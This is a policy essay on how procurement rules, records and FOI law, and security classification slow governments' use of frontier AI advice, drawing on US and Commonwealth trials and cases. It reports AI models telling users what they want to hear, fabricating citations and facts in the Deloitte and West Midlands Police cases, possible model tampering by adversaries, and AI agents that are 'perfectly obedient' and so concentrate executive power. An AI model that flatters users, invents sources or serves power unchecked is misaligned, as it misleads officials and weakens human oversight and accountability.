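# Procurement, Records Law and Security Clearance as Barriers to Governments' Use of Frontier AI Advice

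## What frontier AI advice is and which rules it meets in government

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Ministers and officials can consult one much as they would an economist or a lawyer on their staff. AI advice is the analysis, options, drafts or recommendations the model produces, which an official may use in a decision. Before they can consult a model, they face three sets of rules, on how government buys and approves technology, keeps and discloses its records, and protects classified information.

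Which models count as "frontier" changes over time, and the US government has a narrower term, "covered frontier models". A White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for the term. Because the test concerns hacking, it is little help in judging whether a model is good enough to advise on trade or tax.

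As of December 2026, the best models can read a long file, look up missing information, write code to check a figure and return a reasoned paper in minutes. Officials already use AI widely, though much of that use is new. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), counted more than 3,600 AI uses that 41 US agencies reported for 2025, five times the number for 2023. The count includes all kinds of AI, not just frontier models, and excludes the Pentagon and some intelligence agencies. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in service.

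Companies and lobby groups can usually start using a new model much sooner than government can. An official negotiating with a firm's lawyers may already have a weaker model than they do. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that groups with capable AI may gain political power through profits and AI-assisted lobbying, and that government will need to keep up.

AI advice is different from an automated decision about a citizen, such as denying a benefit or flagging somebody for investigation. US policy makes a similar distinction. Agencies must document testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 445 of these in the 2025 inventories, about 12% of the total. The Biden administration used a wider test that covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which a persuasive memo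 might do. Agencies apply even the narrower test differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency treated uses as outside the category when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while the customs agency labelled similar uses high-impact. The distinction between advice and decisions also weakens when a minister signs whatever the model recommends.

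### One request

Suppose a trade official in a US department is drafting a sanctions package. The draft names firms and banks, estimates the cost to US importers, and includes a paragraph on what two allied governments have privately promised to do. She wants a frontier model to look for weaknesses in the package by working out which targets could reroute their trade, who would retaliate, and how.

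If an official's department has no access to the model, it has to buy it, and *Title 41* of the U.S. Code requires agencies to seek full and open competition unless a statutory exception applies. The purchase may be easier if the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, has already negotiated a price for all of them, as it does for some software. The contract also governs what the official may do with the model. Suppliers have usage policies that forbid certain purposes, and the government may ask for an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the model for every legal purpose whatever the supplier's policy says. By April 2026, Brookings reported, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after a public dispute over uses including surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was the first US company to get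 the label, which is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems and can bar it from government work.

A US agency that has paid for a model still needs approval to use it. An official must first give an authorisation to operate (ATO), a formal acceptance of the security risk of running the system. The official may draw on FedRAMP, the programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. If the newest model is still waiting for approval, staff work with an older one or with none. The access lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability on an approved government system.

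Whether she may paste in the draft depends mostly on whether it contains classified information, which a government restricts by law or policy because its disclosure would harm national security. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the categories that officials may classify include foreign relations, economic matters relating to national security, and information from foreign governments. An authorised official must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and if there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. For foreign government information, however, the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure would cause damage, so the paragraph about the two allies may be enough to stop her from pasting in the whole file. She could cut that paragraph and ask about the rest, but the advice would be worse. Otherwise she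 needs a model on a classified network, which is approved for such information and kept separate from the public internet, and she must carry the draft's classification markings over to any summary she makes there.

Under the order, a compilation of individually harmless facts can also become classified if it reveals a new connection that meets the standard for classification. Frontier models are very good at finding connections, so an official who asks one to assemble public reports on a bank's shipping clients might end up with something more sensitive than anything she typed in.

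US agencies must keep federal records, which are recorded information that an agency makes or receives in public business and that it preserves, or should preserve, as evidence or for its content. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an official's exchange with an AI system is a record depends largely on what she does with it, such as relying on it in a decision or sending it to colleagues. If it is a record, an approved retention schedule sets how long the agency must keep that type of record and when it may destroy it. A chat that only sits on the supplier's servers may not be a record, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

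A journalist could request the sanctions draft under freedom of information (FOI) law, which gives the public a right to request information held by public bodies, subject to exemptions. In the United States, virtually anyone may make a request for any reason, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A requester who is refused can go to court, where the agency has to justify the refusal. An official summary archived in 2019, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, lists exemptions for properly classified material and for privileged memoranda within or between agencies, both of which might well apply to a sanctions draft. The exemptions are generally discretionary, so an agency may sometimes release what it could have withheld.

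The contract and the supplier's own data terms determine who at the supplier can see unclassified material. Classified material has stricter rules. A person may see it only if they have a security clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. A security clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that a person may be given classified information. An engineer who maintains the model and can read classified material passing through it must meet all three conditions, just as the trade official must.

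### What the rules protect

Procurement law protects public money and fair competition for it. Open competition tends to lower prices and makes it harder to steer a contract to a friend. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Statement of guiding principles for the Federal Acquisition System* (2026) describes the aim as the best value for the customer, delivered on time, "while maintaining the public's trust and fulfilling public policy objectives". Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* similarly requires public buyers to have regard to value for money, public benefit, sharing enough information for outsiders to understand their decisions, and acting, and being seen to act, with integrity. The American text includes both timeliness and fairness, so an official who complains that a model reached her a year late and a firm that complains it was not allowed to compete are both appealing to procurement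 law's own purposes.

Records and FOI laws protect people's ability to find out later what a government did and why. The goals in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code begin with accurate and complete documentation of the government's policies and transactions, but also include preventing unnecessary records, so Congress did not mean officials to keep everything. According to the National Archives, officials' successors need the record to carry on the work, Congress needs it to scrutinise that work, and people need it when the work affects their legal or financial rights. FOIA, which Congress enacted in 1966, opens that record to everyone else. The Supreme Court has described FOIA's basic purpose as an informed citizenry, able "to hold the governors accountable to the governed". The Court has also recognised that Congress sought a workable balance between this purpose and the government's need to protect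 some information.

Classification protects the country from the harm that disclosure would do, and officials are supposed to choose the label according to how serious that harm would be. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. Clearances serve the same purpose by limiting who may see classified information. The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which governs clearances, justifies them on the ground that a leak can cause irreparable damage to national security and loss of life. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If a model gave the trade official bad advice and she took it, the mistake alone would not justify classifying the exchange.

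### Statute, regulation, policy and habit

Some of the barriers the official faces are set by law and some are not, and the difference determines who could remove them. Statutes require departments to compete contracts and keep records, and they give the public the right to request those records. A department can waive these requirements only where Congress has written in an exception, and there are several. Title 41, for instance, allows noncompetitive procedures in set circumstances and simplified procedures for small purchases.

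The executive writes regulations under powers that statutes grant, and can rewrite them, usually after public notice and comment. The important one here is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025) set out an overhaul to remove text that was neither "required by statute" nor "essential to sound procurement". The council, which writes the FAR, expected to cut about 171,000 words, so a great deal of the procurement burden came from the executive branch. However, word counts are a poor measure of delay, and the competition duty remains after the cut.

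The council's approach shows how much room government has to change its own procurement rules. The council first published model text, which agencies had 30 days to adopt through "class deviations", or standing departures from the regulation, according to the National Law Review. Formal rulemaking followed, with four proposed rules on 23 June 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within government. Under the proposals, however, clauses without a statutory basis stay in effect until a rulemaking removes them, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. But forms would move from the regulation to a website, where officials could update them without rulemaking.

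Classification works differently because most of its rules are in executive orders. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* provisions, which Congress passed in 1994, require the president to issue an order or regulation setting clearance procedures that are binding on the whole executive branch. A president can therefore change much of this system by issuing a new order, but a cabinet secretary cannot. Presidents have been slow to use that power on classification itself. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the system, confirmed in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* that the 2009 executive order still defined the rules.

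The layer below these is agency policy, such as a department's list of approved tools or its instructions on what staff may type into them. The head of the department can change it by memo. The National Archives leaves it mainly to each agency to decide whether AI material is a record, based on the agency's own needs and practices, so two departments could treat the same chat differently and both follow the rules.

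Some practices rest only on habit, with no written rule behind them. Staff may ask for a lawyer's sign-off because the last team did, or assume that whatever the rulebook omits is forbidden. In US procurement that assumption is wrong, because the FAR's guiding principles let officials treat a practice as permissible if it serves the government's interest, the FAR does not address it, and no law, executive order or other regulation prohibits it. Even so, habits can be hard to change. Technologists interviewed by Brookings stressed how much they had needed a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment, and in many cases a White House directive had given them cover.

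### Three views

People who have looked at these rules disagree about what to do with them. Some want to loosen them. Vaintrob would streamline procurement and remove non-critical barriers, arguing that a government short of AI will handle crises badly and may then adopt it in a rush. She concedes that hasty adoption could let outsiders subvert government decisions or lead to unsafe deployments. Others would keep the rules because they protect accountability. They argue that a minister who acts on a model's advice should leave at least as full a record as one who acts on a civil servant's. Still others think money, skills and old systems matter more than law. Brookings gives much of its attention to scarce technical staff, cautious managers and budgets that agencies must plan a year and a half ahead. The camps overlap a good deal, since Vaintrob also wants more technical staff and Brookings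 also wants procurement reform.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute how much of the lag in government access comes from legal requirements and how much from unfilled posts and old computers. They also dispute whether officials ask models worse questions, or turn to unapproved tools, when they know a journalist might read the exchange, and whether models on classified networks are so far behind public ones that their advice is worse. Other disagreements are about power and values, and better data will not settle them. These include whether the supplier or the government should have the final say on what a model may do, and how long a delay to accept for the sake of a reliable record of the government's reasons.

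## The case for loosening the rules

People who want looser rules usually begin with governments' slowness to adopt AI. In an April 2025 essay for Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, Vaintrob argued that the US government's lag behind private companies is dangerous and likely to grow. Her evidence for the lag was fairly thin. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Federal use has grown quickly since she wrote, though Brookings found it concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Companies have kept adopting AI too, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

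### Vaintrob's argument

Her main worry is that a government that trails the firms it oversees may not understand an AI-driven emergency in time to act, and that companies could take "increasingly consequential actions without regulators' understanding or supervision". Agencies could not catch up once the emergency had begun, because they would first have to train staff, hire and vet new people, and alter sensitive systems. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also starts from the idea that government has AI work to do that companies cannot do for it. One example is working out where the technology is heading, which the institute wants partly so that government can deregulate in advance.

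A commenter named Michael on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vaintrob also posted the essay, objected that governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling, not incompetent. Officials who depended on AI might become even less willing to restrict it. Vaintrob replied that government needs both willingness and competence, and is not on track for competence. That is a reasonable answer, but it means good models are only one of several conditions for handling a crisis well. The objection is weaker outside AI regulation. The trade official with the sanctions draft is already willing to act and mainly wants to know whether her plan will work.

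Vaintrob also thinks a constant delay does more harm over time, because if AI improves faster than linearly, "lagging by a fixed amount of time will translate to a growing capability gap". Suppose the government is always one year behind the best models. If capability rises by a fixed amount each year, the gap stays the same. If capability doubles every year, the gap doubles every year too. But the government still has half the capability of the leaders, as it did at the start, and that share falls only if capability starts doubling faster.

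How much this matters depends on the work. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as finding errors in a tariff schedule, a year's delay means a year without help, however fast the best models improve. Vaintrob's point is much stronger when the government faces an opponent whose model keeps improving, such as a hacker or a company's legal team, because the size of the opponent's lead then matters. She accepts that the gap might not widen if AI progress levels off, if adoption becomes a top national priority, or if the government starts to control AI development directly.

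Vaintrob finally argues that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption later more likely. Pressure to automate builds until a crisis comes, and agencies then skip testing and security work. By then there may be fewer suppliers, which would weaken the government's bargaining position, and the models may act more on their own, which would make them more dangerous to deploy untested. Michael asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies want more AI. Vaintrob answered that she meant a foreign hack that exposed how weak government systems were, or an attack that an agency had been too slow to stop. Michael also complained that she gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. She said this was one of the points she was more confident about, but did not elaborate.

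Vaintrob suggests preparing for a rush by having people outside government build tools that agencies could deploy quickly. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that agencies would still have to approve those tools, buy them and train staff to use them. If so, that is a reason to fix the approval process before a crisis.

Vaintrob supports faster adoption, but not regardless of the risks. She concedes that whoever controls the government's AI systems could shape what they do or use them to reach sensitive data, and that reliance on AI companies could weaken oversight of them. Automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and other countries might treat American adoption as a threat and race to match it. Even steady adoption could backfire if officials became used to the risks.

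She therefore looks for measures that help both speed and safety. Agencies could accept each other's authorisations to operate, use standard contract terms, and separate low-risk from high-risk uses so that the rules fit the stakes. She would pair this with better data systems, more technical staff, and testing before deployment in high-stakes areas. She thinks safeguards should be easy to follow because overstretched agencies drop burdensome ones, especially in a crisis. Most of her proposals concern procurement, approval and hiring. They include faster clearances for technical recruits, but none of them would loosen records or FOI law.

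### The Pentagon's argument

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has argued for speed on different grounds, and he accepts more danger to get it. He wrote in the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how reliably a model does what people intend.

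Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. He wanted three million civilian and military staff to have the models, at every classification level. His memorandum also requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts.

He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. His list of obstacles included authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, data sharing and hiring. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks,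 not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board cannot waive the duties to compete contracts and keep federal records, because they are set by statute.

Hegseth did not estimate either of the risks he was comparing. His argument is most convincing where an enemy with a better model could act first, as in cyber defence. It is weaker for briefing papers, where a few weeks' delay seldom leads to deaths. Vaintrob would keep testing in high-stakes areas, while Hegseth says it is one of the things that slow the military down. She also lists an AI race as a danger of government adoption, whereas he takes the race as given. The memorandum looks a little like the rush she warned about, since one trigger she named was a sudden rise in an administration's interest in AI.

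The strategy also ties future funding mainly to how much staff use the systems and to "mission impact". High usage could just mean that a tool is convenient, so the department's ability to tell whether its decisions have improved will depend on how it defines "mission impact".

### Giving overseers the same tools

Some people argue for loosening the rules on grounds of accountability, though it is more often cited as a reason to keep them. A legislature, auditor or regulator without good models may be unable to check an executive or a company that has them. Vaintrob points out that power could shift within government without anyone planning it, because bodies that use AI well can handle more work and so take on more responsibility. When she wrote, the Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts. She imagines systems that find waste or corruption and report it to congressional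 committees. She also worries that government may be unable to verify what AI companies say about their safety testing.

Ministers may need similar help with their own departments. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that better-informed ministers should be able to challenge officials more constructively. It also warns that ministers could instantly get superficial talking points on any subject and become too attached to them, which would make it harder for officials to give good advice.

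Overseers who buy models from the companies they oversee have a conflict of interest. Vaintrob thinks firms such as Microsoft may already benefit from being government suppliers in ways that harm the country. She suggests building in-house expertise, maintaining a market with several suppliers, and partly separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

Even if those remedies work, the accountability argument supports only some kinds of loosening. It supports quicker buying and approval, particularly for oversight bodies, because faster access for the executive alone would leave Congress and the auditors further behind. The Pentagon's 30-day target helps neither of them. The argument is a poor one for keeping fewer records, because auditors need documents to give their models, and records law obliges departments to keep those documents.

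### Whether officials decide better with a model

All of these arguments assume that officials with better models will make better decisions. Governments have run large trials of AI assistants, but most measured time saved. The UK Government's biggest trial gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, but the trial had no formal comparison group. In a six-month Australian trial covering 7,600 people in more than 60 agencies, staff reported saving an hour a day, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024). Agencies nominated the participants, so they may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

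The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a better design, surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but no one checked these ratings independently. The department did not assign licences at random or measure anything before the trial.

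Another British department, the Department for Business and Trade, counted time savings more strictly in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Licence holders kept a diary of each task for a week, and analysts counted the time as a loss if they threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. The analysts found small savings on most kinds of task but no evidence that these had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. The diaries recorded about 1,400 uses, including 234 transcripts or summaries of meetings and 114 drafts of reports or briefings, but none of the named categories covered weighing up a decision.

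The best evidence on quality comes from a randomised trial with 143 staff of Ireland's central bank, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants chose either to answer questions about an insurer's financial report or to analyse a large insurance dataset, and graders did not know who had used AI. On the document task, the AI group scored 17% higher than the control group, averaging 2.21 against 1.89, and reported taking 33 minutes instead of 50. On the data task, the AI group scored 12% lower, with 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, and was no faster.

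The detailed results are less encouraging for anyone who wants advice on hard questions. The document tool helped most when the answer sat in one section of the report, and users did worse when they had to gather material from across the report. The biggest gains went to people who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test. Graders could also mark the answers against a rubric or a known answer, so the tasks were quite different from judging whether to impose sanctions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much better at data analysis. That gives some support to the case for speed, since an approved tool that is two years old still has the old weaknesses.

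*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026), a larger randomised study, found no significant benefit from offering access to an assistant that answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. The study offered the assistant immediately to 2,212 people working in policy and development, few of them government officials, and made another 552 wait. Among the 364 who completed the final survey, the two groups reported no significant difference in time saved or work produced. People who returned to the tool reported saving more time, roughly two to four hours a week, but they had chosen to return and the result was statistically weak. The control group could also use other AI services, and 80% of the non-users surveyed had done so in the previous week. The trial is therefore better evidence about adding a specialist tool than about giving AI to people who have none.

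One trial suggests that restrictions can make a model less useful. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost two-thirds of users considered Copilot suitable for basic administrative work, but that it had limited value for more complex tasks. It attributed this to Copilot's own limitations, to privacy and security restrictions that reduced its quality, or to both. It did not separate the two, so it is unclear how much loosening the rules would have helped.

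Officials also need to know when to ignore a model. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people with some university education in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the other participants. They did so 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. This information made little difference to how often the other participants changed their answers.

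Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, though they cannot prove it. The cadets also had less reason to change their minds because they were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%. If training is the explanation, faster access would work better combined with training, which is close to what Vaintrob recommends.

None of these studies gave some officials the newest model and others an older one, so none of them measures the effect of the access lag. Few governments systematically measure how generative AI performs, according to the OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government*. Leigh and Wong (2024) registered a trial that is much more relevant to policy advice, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*. Australian public servants would do four policy tasks, two with AI and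 two without, and senior colleagues would grade the advice. The plan was for only 10 to 20 participants, and the registry lists no results. A trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, will test whether a specialised model leads to more use of research in economic policymaking, which its investigators say has not been tested. It is due to finish in January 2028.

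## The case for keeping the rules

Defenders of the rules can argue that the harm from delay is a guess, since none of the trials measured it, and they can point to purchases and decisions that went wrong because someone rushed them. Soon after the British government published a plan to promote AI adoption across the economy, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called buying AI faster "a very bad idea" in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*. He drew on a National Audit Office report, which found that government had too few people with digital commercial skills and awarded digital contracts with too little preparation. He thought buying faster would make these problems worse, and that some of the results might be impossible to fix later.

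Vaintrob, by contrast, thinks waiting makes the government's position worse. The effect of waiting depends largely on whether governments use the time to acquire the skills they lack, and Sanchez-Graells was not optimistic that they would.

### Competition and lock-in

An agency is locked in to a supplier when moving data, retraining staff and rewriting software would cost so much that it stays even if the product gets worse. Open competition makes the agency state what it needs and compare suppliers before signing. Published contracts let competitors and journalists see who got the money and look for favouritism. Having several suppliers probably matters more for advice than for laptops, because ministers who all consulted one company's model would share its blind spots.

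Competition rules have a poor record of preventing lock-in, though. EU law generally requires public bodies to open large contracts to competition, yet Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) concluded that these bodies' purchasing had by default strengthened proprietary, non-European suppliers, "locking institutions into closed ecosystems".

Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, criticised Britain for trying to regulate the public sector's AI through contracts, which assumes that the buyer is strong enough to set the rules. In practice the buyer has to discipline its own colleagues as well as the supplier, and it relies on standards the industry wrote. The supplier largely controls the benchmarks and assesses itself against them. In remarks published by the University of Bristol, Sanchez-Graells called it "fanciful"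 to hope that the state's buying power will rein in Big Tech. Lynskey (2024), reviewing his work in *Can The Buyer Beware?*, warned that procurement law might even help to legitimise private power at the state's expense.

He thinks current procurement law is too weak, and wants an independent authority to approve technical standards and license public bodies' use of digital technology. That would add a stage to the process, so his position is hard to use in defence of the law as it stands. A department that wants a model to criticise its drafts could easily wait longer for the licence than for the purchase. The competition argument is strongest for large, long contracts that other systems will come to depend on, and much weaker for a small subscription that the department can cancel next month.

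### Reconstructing a decision

The best recent evidence for keeping records comes from a lawsuit over humanities grants. In April 2025, staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), federal judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

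She worked out how it had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Justin Fox, a DOGE staffer, had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters. The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. Fox did not define DEI for the model, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

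Fox put the answers into the lists he gave to the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who testified that he had not known AI was involved. McDonald asked Fox to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendations. The termination letters still carried McDonald's signature, and the government argued in court that he had made the decision. That claim would have been hard to disprove without the emails and spreadsheets.

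People who want lighter record-keeping can fairly reply that the evidence came out through discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and that this required plaintiffs with lawyers and a legal right to sue. The historians say the same documents show breaches of the Federal Records Act, and they asked for sanctions over deleted text and Signal messages, so the duty to keep records had not preserved everything. The ruling also came 13 months after the cancellations, by which time one plaintiff had lost a fellowship that depended on NEH money.

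A narrower duty to keep the prompt, the output and a note of how the official used it would have preserved the evidence about ChatGPT, but not the emails that showed who was in charge. Requesters can obtain some exchanges under FOI law without a lawsuit, as happened with the British minister Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT, but they have to suspect that the exchanges exist.

### Faults that buyers cannot see

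A minister who can judge whether a memo is well argued still cannot easily tell whether the supplier's engineers can read her prompts or whether somebody has tampered with the model. Security reviewers are supposed to find out before she relies on it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that adversaries could corrupt data or manipulate models to do damage without firing a shot. They are especially concerned that AI systems filter information and so shape the options commanders see. A missing good option would be harder for an official to notice than a bad recommendation. Annett and Giordano also think competition with other states can make institutions less willing to evaluate a system thoroughly, which is a reasonable worry about the Pentagon's 30-day target.

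However, a security review usually checks whether a system protects information, not whether its advice is good. An authorisation to operate would not have stopped ChatGPT from classifying a history of plastics as DEI. Reviewers also examine a particular version of a model, and suppliers replace their models often, so a slow review may approve a version the supplier no longer recommends. Security review is therefore justified as a protection against leaks and tampering, but two recent failures suggest that sound advice needs other checks.

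### Two faulty reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

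Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that the department learned of the errors on 22 August, when a journalist sent it a list of them. One author had confirmed that two works attributed to her did not exist. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte told the finance department that the employment department had known the cause. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors.

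An outside reader caught the mistakes, which the procurement process and the agreement on AI tools had missed. He could do so because the department had published the report. The contract made the final payment depend on a report of professional quality, so Rishniw demanded A$97,587.11 back, and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000. That was a little over a fifth of the contract's original value of about A$440,000, which anyone could look up in the government's public list of contracts. FOI law also helped by making public the dispute over who had told whom about the AI. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

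In Britain, West Midlands Police gave a council safety group false information about fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October 2025 the group advised that none of them should get tickets for a match in Birmingham. A police report written for a further meeting on 24 October mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable said his force had not used AI, but England's chief inspector of police learned from an interviewee that the match had come from a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

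The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers had not initially told the chief constable about it. He gave MPs two wrong explanations, "social media scraping" and then a Google search, before correcting himself in writing.

Copilot's effect on the ban is less clear. Cooke attributed only the invented match to Copilot, and that appeared after the group's first decision. The committee saw confidential evidence that some claims about disorder at a match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It also said that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, contained AI-generated material. Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias, so the false material may have done harm mainly by supporting what officers already believed.

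Procurement rules played no visible part in exposing this. *The Sunday Times* checked the force's claims with the Dutch police, MPs asked questions, and Cooke's inspectors interviewed 20 people. The force had an internal check, but some of the report's contents never went through its intelligence unit. Poor records also hindered scrutiny. Nobody recorded a crucial video meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. *The Jewish Chronicle* reported that the force later paused its use of Copilot. That use was already unauthorised, so a ban on unauthorised tools would not have helped much.

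### The duties of a human adviser

Suppose the trade official with the sanctions draft consulted a retired banker instead of a model. If her agency hired him as a temporary employee, US criminal law would bar him from working on matters that affected his own finances. He would need a clearance to read anything classified. If he joined a group of outside advisers, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would generally require the group to have a charter, a balanced membership and meetings open to the public. The Act covers groups, so it would not apply if she phoned him for his own opinion. If he lied or took a bribe, he could lose his job or go to prison.

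These duties often work imperfectly. The Birmingham safety group included councillors who had campaigned against the match, and one of them did not declare this at the first meeting. She stepped aside from a later meeting on the group's advice. The Home Affairs Committee still thought the councillors had had too much opportunity to influence the outcome, but it at least knew whose interests to examine.

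A model has no finances to declare and can't be imprisoned, and the 1972 Act's language about committees and members fits it badly. The Act would not require the official to balance one company's model with another's. Some duties do apply to the supplier. Its engineers may need clearances, and US procurement rules require officials to look for contractors whose other business could bias their work. That could matter if the official asked a model about export controls on AI chips, since its maker may have a large stake in them.

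Responsibility is harder to transfer. After the Australian report, Deloitte's chief executive apologised to the department in a letter and wrote, "We take responsibility" (Deloitte, 2025), though according to the letterhead a statutory scheme limits the firm's liability. An AI company's standard terms, by contrast, usually leave the customer to check the output, so an official who passes on a model's mistake is probably responsible for it.

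A model does have some advantages over the banker. It has no relatives bidding for the contract, and she can ask it the same question fifty times in different words to see whether the answer changes. She would be wise to do so, because models can be too ready to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after it developed this problem. In the NEH case, McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave Fox reasons to cancel grants because his repeated requests suggested that he wanted them. She based this on how poor the reasons were, and her opinion cites no test of the model.

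A simpler possible explanation is that ChatGPT answered the question Fox typed, since almost anything relates "at all" to diversity. He never asked whether the NEH should cancel the grant, which was the question that mattered, and a human expert might well have pointed that out. Current models are better at pointing out such problems than those of early 2025, but an official who wants a particular answer can still phrase the question to get it, and other people can find that out only from the prompt.

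### An administration that cannot refuse

Governments need people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. Even a president who could fire almost any agency head would struggle to control the roughly three million civilian employees in those agencies, according to a discussion published by Executive Functions.

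Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argued that AI could weaken this check and described five ways it would concentrate presidential power. The last, as DiNapoli (2026) summarises it, is that a president might achieve the complete control of the executive branch that some lawyers believe the constitution already grants. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written for LawAI, expect AI to start replacing federal workers sooner or later, under this administration or another. They write that AI agents, unlike human staff, "may be perfectly obedient" to the president and his senior officers.

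AI can weaken the checks on a minister by giving advice as well as by carrying out orders. A minister who plans something improper usually needs a lawyer to find a legal basis, an economist to cost it and an official to write it up, and any of them might object, resign or call a journalist. A model could do all three jobs in an afternoon. If the minister's office has to buy the model, get it authorised and keep records of its exchanges, at least a few other people know that the model exists and can ask what it is for.

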